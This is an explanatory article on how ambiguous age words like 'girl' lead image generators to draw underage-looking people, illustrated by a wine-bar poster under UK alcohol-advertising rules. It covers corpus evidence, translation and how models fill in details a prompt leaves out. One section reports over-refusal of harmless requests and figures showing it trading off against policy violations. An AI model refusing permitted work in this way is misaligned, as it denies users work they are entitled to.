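# How ambiguous but harmless wording in user requests leads AI models to produce prohibited content

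## What it means for a harmless request to produce prohibited content

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language. Prohibited content is output that the developer's usage policies or the law forbids. A model can produce it even for a user who did not want it. This happens when a word in the request has several meanings, or the request leaves out a detail that the output must include, and the model chooses a meaning or detail that makes the output prohibited. Much of the research on prohibited content instead concerns people who deliberately try to get it.

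Suppose the owner of a wine bar in Britain asks a text-to-image model (one that draws pictures from written descriptions) for a poster advertising a "girls' night". The owner means adult friends around a table, but the picture shows four people who look about sixteen, each with a glass of wine. The request was harmless, but the owner cannot use the poster.

### How "girl" leaves the age open

In everyday speech, "ambiguous" can describe almost any unclear remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) draws finer distinctions, and three of them are relevant to the poster. A word is lexically ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the sentence does not settle which one the speaker intends. "There is a bat in the garage" could refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A word is vague when its meaning has no sharp boundary. "Bald" has one meaning,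 but no particular number of hairs marks the point where baldness begins. A sentence can be underspecified, or missing a detail, even when every word is clear. Someone with sisters in three cities who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has not said which city. To understand such remarks fully, a listener has to choose a meaning for the ambiguous word, decide where the vague word stops applying, or supply the missing detail.

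The word "girl" can be lexically ambiguous, vague and underspecified. Merriam-Webster lists several senses, including a female child from birth to adulthood, a young woman and, with the warning "sometimes offensive", a woman of any age. Even the sense "young woman" is vague, since no particular birthday ends a woman's youth. The dictionary also lists an informal American sense, a female friend, which is probably the closest to what the bar owner meant. That sense underspecifies age because a friend can be fifteen or fifty.

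None of this need trouble a human reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ambiguous sentence does not always leave doubt about what the speaker meant, and that the setting often supplies what the words omit. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should be cooked, but a diner would complain if it came raw, while a customer at the butcher's would not. A wine bar similarly suggests that the people in it are adults, and a human designer would draw them that way without a second thought. The text-to-image model has the same clue in its prompt but may give it too little weight. It also can't leave age unspecified, as a writer could, because any face it draws will look a certain age.

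### A rule about how old people look

The poster conflicts with a UK advertising rule. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the country's code for non-broadcast advertising, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces it. Under rule 18.16, people who drink or play a significant role in an advertisement featuring alcohol "must neither be nor seem to be under 25". That wording was still current in July 2026, when it appeared in the ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026). Younger people may appear, for instance at a family celebration, as long as they are obviously not drinking. According to the ASA, this section of the code covers any marketing that features or refers to alcoholic drinks, so it applies to a bar's poster. CAP advises advertisers that anyone who features prominently will probably count as playing a significant role.

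The words "nor seem to be" mean that an advertisement can break the rule even if everyone in it is old enough. In a 2012 case that CAP describes, an alcohol brand produced photographic identification showing that its five models were all at least 25 when the advertisement first appeared. The ASA still upheld the complaint, because two of them looked younger and consumers would see them that way. Clothes can also affect the decision. In 2023 the ASA thought that loungewear and minimal make-up accentuated a model's youthful appearance. A person drawn by an AI model has no date of birth, so only the part of the rule about seeming can apply, and the owner's good faith is no defence.

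It can be unclear whether a person looks under 25. For its 2026 report, the ASA used age-prediction software and then human experts to examine 4,841 online alcohol and gambling advertisements with faces in them. The experts rated 1.7% as clear breaches and put another 7.8%, more than four times as many, in a middle category where viewers might disagree about whether a person looked under 25. This doubt arose even though these were mostly photographs of real people, who have actual ages.

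The advertising code binds advertisers and is neither a statute nor an AI developer's policy. A poster that breaches it is prohibited content in the strict sense only if the developer's own policy or the law also forbids the picture. This example assumes that the developer forbids pictures of drinkers who look underage. The advertising rule is still a useful guide to how such a ban works, because it is public, has a history of decided cases, and depends on what viewers see.

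### Intent and output

What the user wanted and what the model produced can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Acceptable output | Prohibited output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless intent | The bar owner gets a poster of women who are plainly adults | The bar owner gets a poster of drinkers who look like teenagers |
| Harmful intent | Someone seeks forbidden material and gets a refusal or something innocuous | Someone seeks forbidden material and gets it |

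The bar owner's case belongs in the top right cell. Most safety testing has focused on the bottom row, where the user is an adversary.

Real requests do not divide neatly into benign and malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a grader with three levels of intent: definitely benign, unclear, and definitely malicious. The unclear level covers requests that may look innocent but that someone could misuse, such as a request for code to recover one's own account when the same code would also open other people's. The researchers graded the severity of harm separately from intent, using a different prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the underlying task fixed and varies only the purpose. Its reason is that malicious test prompts tend to be more specific or more technical than benign ones, so a model that seems to respond to intent may be responding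 to writing style.

A disguised malicious request can look exactly like an honest one. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* defines "user prompt attacks" as prompts designed to provoke a model into behavior it was trained to avoid, and notes that some are subtle. If an attacker and a bar owner type the same sentence and receive the same picture, the attacker's case belongs in the bottom right cell and the owner's in the top right. The cases differ only in intent, which the software can't observe directly. Intent still affects which remedy works, because suspending accounts may deter attackers but does nothing for a user who had no idea that anything could go wrong.

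Google researchers have given the mismatch between request and result a name. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, say that harm amplification occurs when

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

where *t* is the text of the prompt, *i* is the image, *H* is a score for how harmful each of them is on its own, and τ is a margin. They leave the size of the margin to whoever runs the product. In one of their examples, a request for a picture of a person letting out frustration returned an image with blood spatter. They argue that such cases may pose a greater risk than deliberate attacks, since they expose people who did not go looking for harmful material.

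The formula does not include the user's intent. A well-disguised attack also combines a low score for the text with a high score for the image, so it counts as harm amplification just as the poster does. Harm amplification is therefore a wider category than the top right cell. Hao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest whose participants set out to find failures. Many of those prompts may read as harmless, but because their writers were looking for failures, a rate measured on such data does not show how often ordinary users meet the problem.

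### From the request to the picture

A commercial image service has several stages, and the mistake about age can enter or be caught at more than one of them. The system prompt comes before anything the user types. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (The Verge, 2025) describes it as a set of standing instructions that developers use to direct a model's responses. These instructions can address how the model interprets a single word. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* (Belanger, 2026) reports that xAI's rules for its chatbot Grok included the statement that "girl" does not necessarily imply underage.

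A prompt filter examines the request before the model draws anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two checks at this point. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and refuses violations. A separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind prompts, then examines the text and any uploaded pictures. The wine-bar request should pass both checks because it is harmless.

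The image model then draws the picture and determines what the people at the table look like. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that a model would still generate bad content even if all its users had good intent. He said this is because the training data may link ordinary phrases to younger-looking people. Georges was reasoning about Grok as an outsider and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on anyone having bad intent.

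The output classifier, software that checks the finished image before the user sees it, comes last. In OpenAI's system, the monitor that examined the prompt also checks the image. This check is decisive for the poster because the youthful faces did not exist at any earlier stage. Whether it helps depends on what the classifier is designed to detect. Microsoft's standard filters cover hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm, and a cheerful picture of teenage-looking wine drinkers does not clearly fit any of these categories. If Microsoft's filtering system is down, the request goes through without this check.

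### Two errors that pull against each other

A model that refused every request would never produce a prohibited picture, but it would be completely useless, as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is the opposite error to producing prohibited content, and reducing one often increases the other. A filter that blocked every prompt containing "girls" and "wine" would stop the bad poster, but it would also turn away every wine bar planning a girls' night. The table of intent and output doesn't separate over-refusal from success, because a refusal contains nothing prohibited and so falls in the top left cell with the poster that the owner wanted.

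When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, it measured the trade-off between preventing policy violations and avoiding over-refusal, as reported in the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). The company tested its safeguards on prompts derived from outside testers' attacks. With filters on the prompt and the output alone, the system avoided violating policy in 95.5% of cases and avoided over-refusal in 94.1%. When the chat model could also refuse, avoidance of policy violations rose 1.6 percentage points to 97.1%, while avoidance of over-refusal fell 8.5 points to 85.6%. Ordinary traffic would give different figures, since these prompts came from people trying to break the system, but the trade-off is in the direction one would expect.

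Many words unrelated to age cause one error or the other. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process wants to stop a running program, and Röttger and colleagues included questions of this kind to find models that react to the alarming word and ignore what follows it. The Russian word *свидание* means only a social meeting, but some image systems translate prompts into English before drawing, and the user never sees the translation. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes how the English word "date" can then produce a picture of the fruit or of a calendar.

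These mistakes are a nuisance, but they are easy to spot. Someone who wanted a picture of a couple at dinner and got a bowl of fruit knows at once that the model took the wrong meaning. Mistakes with age words are harder to spot because the meanings are so similar. "Girl" can mean a child or a young woman, and both can appear in similar scenes. In a picture, the two may differ by a few details of the face, so the owner might print the poster without noticing the mistake.

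The consequences of a mistake about age also depend on what else the image shows. The wine bar would have to withdraw its poster and might face a ruling from the ASA. If the content is sexual, the same mistake produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A spokesperson for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which processes reports of such material in the United States, told Belanger that sexual images of children are CSAM and illegal whether they are real or computer-generated.

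## What age words such as girl, boy and teen mean in use

Dictionaries list the senses of "girl" but not how often people use each one. Linguists estimate this by checking whom the word refers to each time it occurs in a corpus, a large collection of real texts or transcribed speech. A model that always took "girl" to mean a child, or always took it to mean an adult, would misread many ordinary requests.

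### Counting what a word refers to

A concordance lists each occurrence of a word with a few words of context on either side. In lines for "girls" from the Scottish Corpus, one speaker recalls "all girls six or seven in number". Six or seven is the number of girls, though a careless reader could mistake it for their age. Another line mentions girls in white starched dresses on Sundays, and the clothes are the only clue to their age. In both cases the researcher has to go back to the full text.

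To estimate how often "girl" means an adult, a researcher draws a random sample of lines containing the word, labels the person it refers to in each line as a child, an adolescent or an adult, and counts the labels. When the age is unclear, a fourth label is better than a guess. For example, *The company women and men keep* (Gesuato, 2003) quotes a line about "a Colorado girl who becomes an opera singer", who may be a child when the story starts and is presumably an adult when it ends.

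Other lines should not be counted at all. Lancaster University's *Corpora and Sociolinguistics* cites the linguist Janet Holmes's warning that researchers must consider each word's context before classifying it. Her example is "duchess", which should not count as a sexist "-ess" form because English has no neutral alternative to it. Context matters for "boy" too. Horton (2018), in *A Corpus Analysis of Girl and Boy in Spoken Academic English*, searched 1.8 million words of university speech from Michigan, including lectures and seminars. About half of the occurrences of "boy" were in exclamations such as "oh boy", which do not refer to anyone.

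Suppose a researcher labels 400 lines for "girl" and gets the following result. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Label | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 148 | 37% |
| Adolescent | 72 | 18% |
| Adult | 140 | 35% |
| Unclear | 40 | 10% |

The sample will not match the whole corpus exactly. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* lines, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

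The adult share in the corpus is therefore probably between 30% and 40%. With 100 lines, the number Gesuato drew for each word, the margin of error would be about nine points. The formula doesn't account for the 40 unclear lines. If all of them were about adults, the adult share in the sample would be 45%.

The formula also assumes that each line is an independent draw, and words tend to come in bunches. Of the 142 occurrences of "girls" in Horton's Michigan corpus, 87 came from a single guest lecture in women's studies. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

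$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of lines from each text and *ρ* is how strongly lines from the same text resemble one another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the 400 invented lines came in bunches of ten with a *ρ* of 0.3, the margin would nearly double, to nine points. The practical remedy is to take one or two lines from each of many texts.

### How often "girl" means an adult

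The most relevant study is "Looking at girls in corpora of English", published in 2002 by the linguists Robert Sigley and Janet Holmes. They used million-word corpora from New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Horton's literature review, they found that "girl" was three times as likely as "boy" to refer to an adult.

This ratio compares two words and doesn't show what share of the uses of "girl" refer to adults. The ratio would be the same if 30% of girls and 10% of boys in the corpora were adults, or if 75% and 25% were. A designer who wants to know what "girl" usually means needs that share.

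In *The Gone Girl With The Dragon Tattoo On The Train*, the novelist Emily St. John Mandel (2016) examined book titles containing "girl" on the review site Goodreads. She left out children's books, young adult books and books with fewer than 250 ratings. There were 810 titles, according to The Fordham Ram's *Authors Need to Stop Using the Word "Girl" When Titling Books*, and in 65% of them the girl was an adult woman. Leaving out books for younger readers almost certainly raised that share, and publishers choose titles to sell books, so the figure does not carry over to conversation. It does show that "girl" usually refers to an adult in one large and familiar body of English.

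Surveys measure what people call adult women. In Huot (2013), *Language as a Social Reality*, a master's thesis from the University of Northern Iowa, over half of the participants reported "girl" as their main term for adult females, and fewer than a third reported "woman". These figures don't show what share of the uses of "girl" refer to adults, because that also depends on how often people talk about children. A hypothetical speaker might say "girl" for 60% of the women she mentions and 90% of the female children. If she mentions 50 of each, 30 of her 75 uses of "girl" refer to adults, or 40%. If she has the same habits but teaches at a primary school and mentions 10 women and 90 female children, only 6 of her 87 uses refer to adults, or 7%.

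Researchers have also studied collocation, the tendency of certain words to appear together more often than chance would explain. Gesuato examined American and British books and journalism in the Cobuild corpus and listed the 50 words most strongly associated with each of "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man". Several of the words associated with "girl" suggest childhood or adolescence, such as "little", "baby", "teenage" and "adolescent". Others, such as "married" and "lover", suggest adult life. Gesuato gives two possible explanations for the adult words. Writers may treat adult relationships as a fitting topic even for young females, or they may use "girl" for women who are not very young. The lists don't include ages, so choosing between these explanations requires corpus lines labelled with ages.

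Words about looks are common around "girl" too. In Gesuato's sample, words for beauty preceded "girl" four times as often as "boy". Caldas-Coulthard and Moon (2010), in *Curvy, hunky, kinky*, compared the adjectives that British tabloids and broadsheets put before "man", "woman", "girl" and "boy". Horton reports that they found both kinds of newspaper tended to describe women and girls by appearance and sexuality, the tabloids more openly, and that "girl" was three times as frequent in *The Sun* as in the broadsheets. Charlotte Taylor's 2013 study of "boy" and "girl" also found that the words used near "girl" tended to concern appearance and sexuality. This is a hazard for anyone who builds an image model, because "girl" also means a child, and a model trained on such text and its pictures may learn the adult associations along with that meaning.

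### Why "boy" does not work the same way

English speakers apply "girl" to individual adults far more freely than "boy". Horton, drawing on Caldas-Coulthard and Moon and on Taylor, writes that people often do not notice "girl" as an insult when it refers to an adult woman, whereas calling an adult man a "boy" would be insulting. In one lecture in the Michigan corpus, a male student mentioned "girl professors", and another student then spoke of "male professors" rather than boy professors.

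Job labels show the difference between "boy" and "girl". A "delivery boy" or "paperboy" is someone young in a junior job, and few people would use either term for a man of fifty. An "office girl" could be any age from her teens to eighty. Sigley and Holmes argued that labels like "office girl" amount to a linguistic glass ceiling, because the women they describe never grow up into anything more senior. A model can therefore treat "boy" in a job title as some evidence of youth, but "girl" as hardly any.

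"Boy" can also refer to adults. Men go out with "the boys", and members of a "boy band" can be in their forties. These uses are mostly for groups or in set phrases, and the singular is more restricted. The word also has a racist history in the United States, where white Americans long addressed Black men as "boy" to deny them the standing of adults. They also used "girl" for Black women who worked as servants. Among Black women themselves, "girl" is a familiar and affectionate way to address a friend. Both uses of "girl" refer to adults, but the social meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

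Adding "young" widens the gap between "girl" and "boy". Horton's review describes "young girl" as virtually interchangeable with "young woman" in general English, where it usually means a teenager or a woman in her twenties, while a "young boy" is certainly a child. Yet Horton found very few uses of "young girl" to refer to an adult in the Michigan corpus, and none in a British corpus of 1.6 million words of academic speech. A rule that fits novels and newspapers may therefore not fit academic speech.

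### Whether the adult use is fading

In Middle English, "girl" could refer to a child of either sex, and it later narrowed to females. By the nineteenth century it was also an everyday word for a female servant of any age. Feminists of the 1970s objected to calling adult women "girls", particularly at work, and many style guides now advise against it.

It is harder to say how far ordinary usage followed. Holmes's *Inferring language change from computer corpora* examines sexist usage in New Zealand English over 25 years. Choosing which corpora to compare is an immediate problem, even though comparing two dates seems a "stunningly simple" method. If the later corpus contains more romantic fiction, "girl" will be more frequent in it even if nobody has changed how they speak.

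A word such as "girl" can also become more frequent for reasons unrelated to its use for adults. Horton describes a study by John Macalister of the *New Zealand School Journal*, a magazine for schools. In the magazine, "boy" and "boys" outnumbered "girl" and "girls" three to one until 1969–70, but the two pairs were roughly equal by 1999–2000. The most likely explanation is that writers put more female children into their stories.

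In recent decades, the use of "girl" for adult women has probably declined in formal and professional writing but remained common in casual and commercial English, which is closer to how people write prompts. The word was popular in the titles of adult novels. By Mandel's account, nearly 1% of new fiction titles contained it in 2016, which was on course to be its biggest year in decades. More recently, adult women on social media have joked about "girl dinner", a plate of snacks in place of a cooked meal, and "girl math", a way to justify spending. TORCH's *Girl Math, Girl Dinner*, an essay from Oxford's humanities research centre, points out that there is no "boy dinner".

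### Belittling or friendly

People who object to the adult use argue that it lowers women's standing. In *Girl /gɜl/*, a writer for Honi Soit, the University of Sydney's student newspaper, describes an older colleague who called her and another young woman "girls" but referred to a man of her age by name in the same sentence. According to InsideHook's *Why You, A Man, Shouldn't Refer to Adult Women as "Girls"*, the linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet considers the usage suspect unless the speaker would call a man a "boy" in a comparable context and would be happy to receive the same label in return.

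Some experiments support the objection. The blog post *Woman and Girl* describes a small study by Kitto (1989), in which people choosing between job applicants preferred the one described as a "girl" for a low-status position and the one described as a "woman" for a high-status one. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) cites another study, in which women who had been referred to as "girls" felt less confident and saw fewer leadership qualities in themselves.

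Huot's results were weaker. Participants read a description of a character named Erin that called her a "girl", a "woman" or a "person", then rated her maturity, warmth and other traits. The label had no main effect on the ratings. But only 34% of participants correctly recalled which word they had read. Participants may not have noticed the label, so the result is poor evidence that labels do no harm.

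Those who defend the usage hear affection or solidarity in it, especially between women. The InsideHook article criticizes men who say "girls", but the woman who wrote it admits that she routinely uses the word for other women. In the Michigan corpus, even when the women's studies lecture and a panel on women in science are excluded, female speakers said "girls" 41 times and male speakers four times. These counts are not conclusive evidence that women use the word this way, since some of the speakers were discussing teenagers at school rather than greeting their friends.

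The two sides disagree about manners and status, but both accept that people regularly use "girl" for adult women. Otherwise, nobody would complain that the word belittles them. This agreement matters more than the dispute for a model that has to decide how old a person is. The dispute is still relevant because Huot's participants often interpreted "girl" as more childlike than "woman", so the word may suggest someone younger even when it plainly refers to an adult.

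### Teen, young, kid, baby and lady

"Teenager" is more precise than "girl". It covers the seven years from 13 to 19, and few speakers would use it for anyone outside that range. In most countries, however, people legally become adults at 18, so the word covers five years of childhood and two of adulthood. If references to teenagers were spread evenly over those years, two in seven would be to legal adults. The real share is probably lower, because people often say "teen" when they have schoolchildren in mind. "Teen" is underspecified more than it is ambiguous, because it has one meaning that includes both minors and adults.

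The category "adolescent" in a corpus study has the same defect. A researcher who puts a girl of 16 and a woman of 19 under one label can report how often people talk about adolescents, but not about minors. A study meant to inform safety rules would need to separate people under 18 from adults, and perhaps make other age divisions. The wine-bar poster needs a higher threshold than the legal one, because the advertising rule requires drinkers to look at least 25. This excludes every teenager and many adults whom people would call young women.

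"Young" is vague, and the ages it covers depend on the noun. A young professor may be 38, a young gymnast may be 9, and a young grandmother is young only compared with other grandmothers. A model that always treats the word as an instruction to lower someone's age will misread many of these phrases.

"Kid" usually means a child, though older speakers also use it for students and junior colleagues. It is less neutral about sex than it seems. *Kids and Girls* (Leshin, Benitez and colleagues, 2025) examined how 822 pairs of parents and children, mostly in the United States, talked about people in pictures. Parents used neutral labels such as "kid" and "person" more often for boys and men, and labels such as "girl" more often for girls and women. "Girl" may therefore be so common partly because speakers mention a female's sex where they would leave a male's unstated.

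"Baby" means an infant, but adults also use it as an endearment for each other, and before another noun it can mean "youngest", so a "baby sister" may be 40. "Lady" normally means an adult, but parents call a small daughter "young lady" when they scold her, so it is not an entirely safe replacement for "girl". Ferley's *The Semantic Derogation of Female* recalls Muriel Schulz's 1975 argument that "lady" lost standing in many contexts while "gentleman" kept it. Some women now find "lady" condescending, so a service cannot simply expect its users to switch to it.

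### Region, generation and setting

Usage also varies by region. In Scotland and northern England, "lass" can refer to a child or a grown woman, much like "girl", and an image model trained mostly on American text may handle it less reliably. Holmes, Sigley and Terraschke (2009), in *From chairman to chairwoman to chairperson*, compared how often writers in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand use general terms such as "woman" and "man". Such differences show that a count from one country may not hold in another, but they do not show the ages of the people described.

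Adults called "girls" can be of quite different ages, depending on the speaker's generation. Older speakers may use the word for any woman much younger than themselves, so a woman of 80 might call her 45-year-old nurse "the girl who comes in the mornings". Younger women may use it for themselves and their friends, as in jokes about "girl dinner".

The meaning of these words probably depends most on the setting. "The girls" are children in a message from a primary school, players of almost any age in a report from a sports club, and adults in a plan for a hen party. Corpora of a single setting can capture this, but they yield few examples. Horton's British corpus of 1.6 million words contained "girl" or "girls" only 84 times. Even if all 84 uses were independent, the margin of error would be up to 11 percentage points.

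Wang and Ngai (2025), in *You Look like My 14-Year-Old Daughter*, studied sexist language in stories that people posted on Twitter under the tag #everydaysexism. Such complaints are useful for learning what offends people, but they cannot show how often speakers use "girl" for adults, because nobody posts about the times when the word caused no offence.

### When English is not the user's first language

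Many people write prompts in English but think in another language, and other languages divide ages differently. Russian has *devochka* for a female child and *devushka* for a young woman, roughly from her mid-teens into her thirties. *Devushka* can also mean a girlfriend, and customers use it to address a waitress or shop assistant. Bilingual dictionaries commonly translate both words as "girl". When a Russian speaker wants a picture of a *devushka* in a café and asks for a "girl", the prompt doesn't show that she means a young woman rather than a child.

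Automatic translation of a Russian prompt can also lose the age distinction. "Young woman" is often a better translation of *devushka* than "girl", though it is not exact, because a *devushka* may be 16. Russian speakers don't always follow the dictionary distinction either. Groups of adult women friends call one another *devochki*, the plural of the word for a female child, much as English speakers say "girls".

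Spanish similarly separates *niña*, a child, from *chica*, a teenager or young woman, and English "girl" can translate both. In Chinese, *nüsheng* literally means a female student, but many speakers use it for young women who left school years ago, so a word-for-word translation would describe a schoolgirl. *Gender Labels in Flux* (Lang, 2022) examines how the terms for women in China have shifted since the economic reforms that began in the late 1970s, a period in which social media gave women new ways to contest them.

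Learners can make the opposite mistake and assume that "girl" always means a child, because that is often the first definition they learn. Horton proposes a classroom exercise in which students read real sentences containing "girl" and "boy", guess each person's age, and compare guesses with a partner. The proposal suggests that learners can work out little of the adult use from a dictionary.

### What a designer can take from the counts

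A designer can use corpus findings to learn roughly how common each sense of a word is in a given kind of text, which may serve as a starting estimate when a model interprets a request. A designer can also use them to learn which neighbouring words distinguish the senses. The table lists some of these clues for "girl", with the exceptions that make most of them unreliable on their own.

| Context | Usual implication | Exception |
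|---|---|---|
| A stated age, as in "a girl of four" | Settles the matter | A number nearby may count people, not years |
| "Little girl" | A child | Parents say it of grown daughters |
| "Teenage girl" | Aged 13 to 19 | May be on either side of 18 |
| "Young girl" | A child in some settings, a teenager or young woman in others | Depends on the speaker and the kind of text |
| "Married" | An adult | Some countries allow marriage before 18 |
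| "Office girl" | An employee of any age | May be a teenager |

Stated ages are the best of these clues, and they are common after "girl of". Gesuato found 82 phrases in which "of" followed "girl" or "girls" and introduced a description. All but three of the phrases with the singular "girl" gave an age. However, most users do not write prompts this way, because the age seems obvious to them.

None of the corpora described here consists of prompts. Novelists can establish a character's age over whole chapters, and friends in conversation already know whom they are talking about, but someone who asks for a picture may type six words to a system that has no other information about them. The share of uses of "girl" that refer to adults could be higher or lower in prompts than in books or speech. Researchers could find out by labeling a sample of real prompts according to what their writers say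 they meant.

Even a perfect count would describe users only as a group. If 65% of the people who typed "girls" meant adults, as in Mandel's titles, a model that always drew adults would be wrong for the other 35%. One of them might coach an under-12 football team and want a poster for the end-of-season "girls' night", with pizza. The coach and the bar owner use the same phrase, so the pizza and the wine are better evidence of what each of them wants than the frequency of "girl" in English.

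## How a model fills in what the request leaves out

The bar owner's prompt does not specify hairstyles, lighting, the shape of the table or the women's ages, but the finished poster has to show all of these. A text-to-image model fills them in from patterns in its training data, usually a very large set of captioned pictures. Most of these choices, such as the shape of the table, are harmless. The model determines how old the women look in the same way, with no separate step for age.

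### From words to a picture

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) traces the process in Stable Diffusion, a widely studied, openly available model. A component called a text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The encoder learned these numbers from text that appeared alongside pictures, so the numbers for "girls" reflect all the kinds of people whose pictures appeared with that word.

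The model then starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes a little of it at a time. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention links the words of the prompt to regions of the emerging picture and steers those regions toward a match with the words. A pale blur above the table becomes a face, and by the last step the face appears to be a particular age. A decoder converts the result into the image the user sees.

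A huge number of pictures would fit a request for a girls' night in a wine bar, and the starting noise determines which one the owner gets. The same prompt with new noise gives a different picture, perhaps with older women. Autoregressive models, another common type, build an image piece by piece instead of clearing away noise, but they also choose among possibilities learned from data.

The encoder can favor one way of filling a gap before the model starts drawing. Wu and colleagues made about 73,000 sets of three prompts that were identical except for gender, which was unspecified, female or male. The images in each set started from the same noise. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the images from neutral prompts looked more like those from male prompts than those from female prompts. For one group of captions in the oldest version, the embeddings of neutral prompts had a similarity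 of 0.931 to the male ones and 0.909 to the female ones, where 1 is the maximum. This difference is small, but it persisted through every later stage. The study did not measure age, but an encoder could favor one age over another in the same way.

### Age as a sum of possibilities

The role of age can be written as a sum:

$$P(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{image} \mid a, \text{prompt})$$

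Here *a* is a possible age for the people in the picture. *P(a | prompt)* is the probability that the model takes the prompt to be about people of that age, and *P(image | a, prompt)* is the probability that it then draws this particular picture. The formula describes the overall result, although the model does not calculate the sum. It is useful because it separates mistakes in interpreting the word from mistakes in drawing the picture.

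If the model takes "girls" to mean children, the error is in *P(a | prompt)*. Counts of how people use the word are relevant only to that probability. A model can also take the word to mean adults but draw faces that look too young, in which case the error is in *P(image | a, prompt)*.

Suppose the model reads "girls" as children in 5% of pictures and as adults in the other 95%. Every picture of children breaks the rule that drinkers must look at least 25, and so do 20% of the pictures of adults. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of posters that break the rule is then

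$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.24$$

Most violations in this example come from how the model draws the picture. Even a model that never misread the word would break the rule in 20% of pictures.

Even a model that is not especially bad at faces can produce a rate of 20%. If the poster shows four women and each face has a 5.4% chance of looking under 25, about 20% of posters will include at least one such face, assuming the faces vary independently. Friends tend to be close in age, so the chance for each face would have to be somewhat higher to give the same result.

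Image services often return several pictures at once. If each picture has a 20% chance of showing someone who looks under 25, the chance that a batch of four contains at least one such picture is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^4 = 1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. The owner may not mind, because the chance that all four are unusable is only 0.16%, and one good picture is enough. For a developer whose policy forbids such pictures, however, the model has still produced prohibited content in more than half of the batches.

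The calculation also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that half of all prompts never fail and the other half fail 40% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but only 44% of batches contain a bad picture. An owner who uses one of the risky prompts will get at least one bad picture in 87% of batches. A bad first batch is therefore a reason to change the prompt rather than try the same words again.

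### When the model draws both meanings

An image model sometimes draws two meanings of the same word at once. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 17 prompts that each contained a word with two senses. Both senses appeared in 80.3% of the images. When the prompt described a bat flying over a baseball stadium, for example, the model often drew both the animal and a baseball bat. A human reader might hesitate between the two meanings but would not think the sentence was about both.

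The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the problem, so that figure does not measure how often ordinary users met it. Most of the words had a strong default meaning. "Fan" on its own produced the cooling device, and both meanings appeared only when the prompt added a hot sports event, which suits either. Both meanings rarely appeared together when the prompt specified one, as in "fruit bat".

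Later studies found the same fault in newer models. In *Visualizing Ambiguity*, Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) made V-LAB, a dataset of 30 ambiguous prompts. In ten of them, the ambiguity came from a word with two senses. Ten people chose the more natural reading of each of those ten prompts. The researchers then generated ten images per prompt with DALL-E 3 and ten with Stable Diffusion XL, and judged which reading each image showed.

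| Model | The reading most people chose | The other reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% | 38% | 21% |

The study used only ten prompts, so different words could have produced considerably different percentages. A more informative result is that, for about half of the prompts, the ten images from a model did not all show the same reading. A user who finds the right meaning in one image therefore can't assume that the next will have it too.

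*Un-Doubling Diffusion* covers far more words, 171 in all, each with two or more meanings. The researchers gave 11 models one word at a time and generated 50 images for each word. People judged that about 5% of the images showed more than one meaning. This rate is much lower than the one Rassin and colleagues found, probably because a word on its own has no context to suggest a second meaning.

The researchers also had a language model expand the short prompts into longer descriptions before one of the image models drew them. By human judgment, this lowered the rate of double meanings only from 5.5% to 5.0%. Expansion helped much more with Russian words that became ambiguous in English translation. When the language model expanded the prompt in Russian first, the share of images with the wrong meaning fell from 50% to 22%. Expansion could also help with age, since a longer prompt might specify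 "women in their thirties". The age would still be a guess, now made by the language model, but a person or a filter could check it because it would be written in the prompt.

None of these studies tested "girl". *Un-Doubling Diffusion* excluded words whose meanings were too similar to tell apart in a picture, so its list could not have included the child and young-woman senses of "girl". It attributes double meanings to the encoder, which represents an ambiguous word as a mixture of the numbers for its different senses. A mixture of the two senses of "bat" can appear as two separate objects. For "girl", the result might be a single face between a child's and a woman's. It would look like an ordinary teenager's, so the error would not be visible.

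### Why one detail changes another

Age, dress and setting are correlated in photographs. School uniforms usually appear on children and wedding dresses on adults, so when a model draws either one, that detail is strong evidence about the age to draw with it. Suppose the training data includes 1,000 pictures captioned "girls' night", divided as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | Look under 25 | Look 25 or over | Total |
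|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| No balloons | 120 | 480 | 600 |

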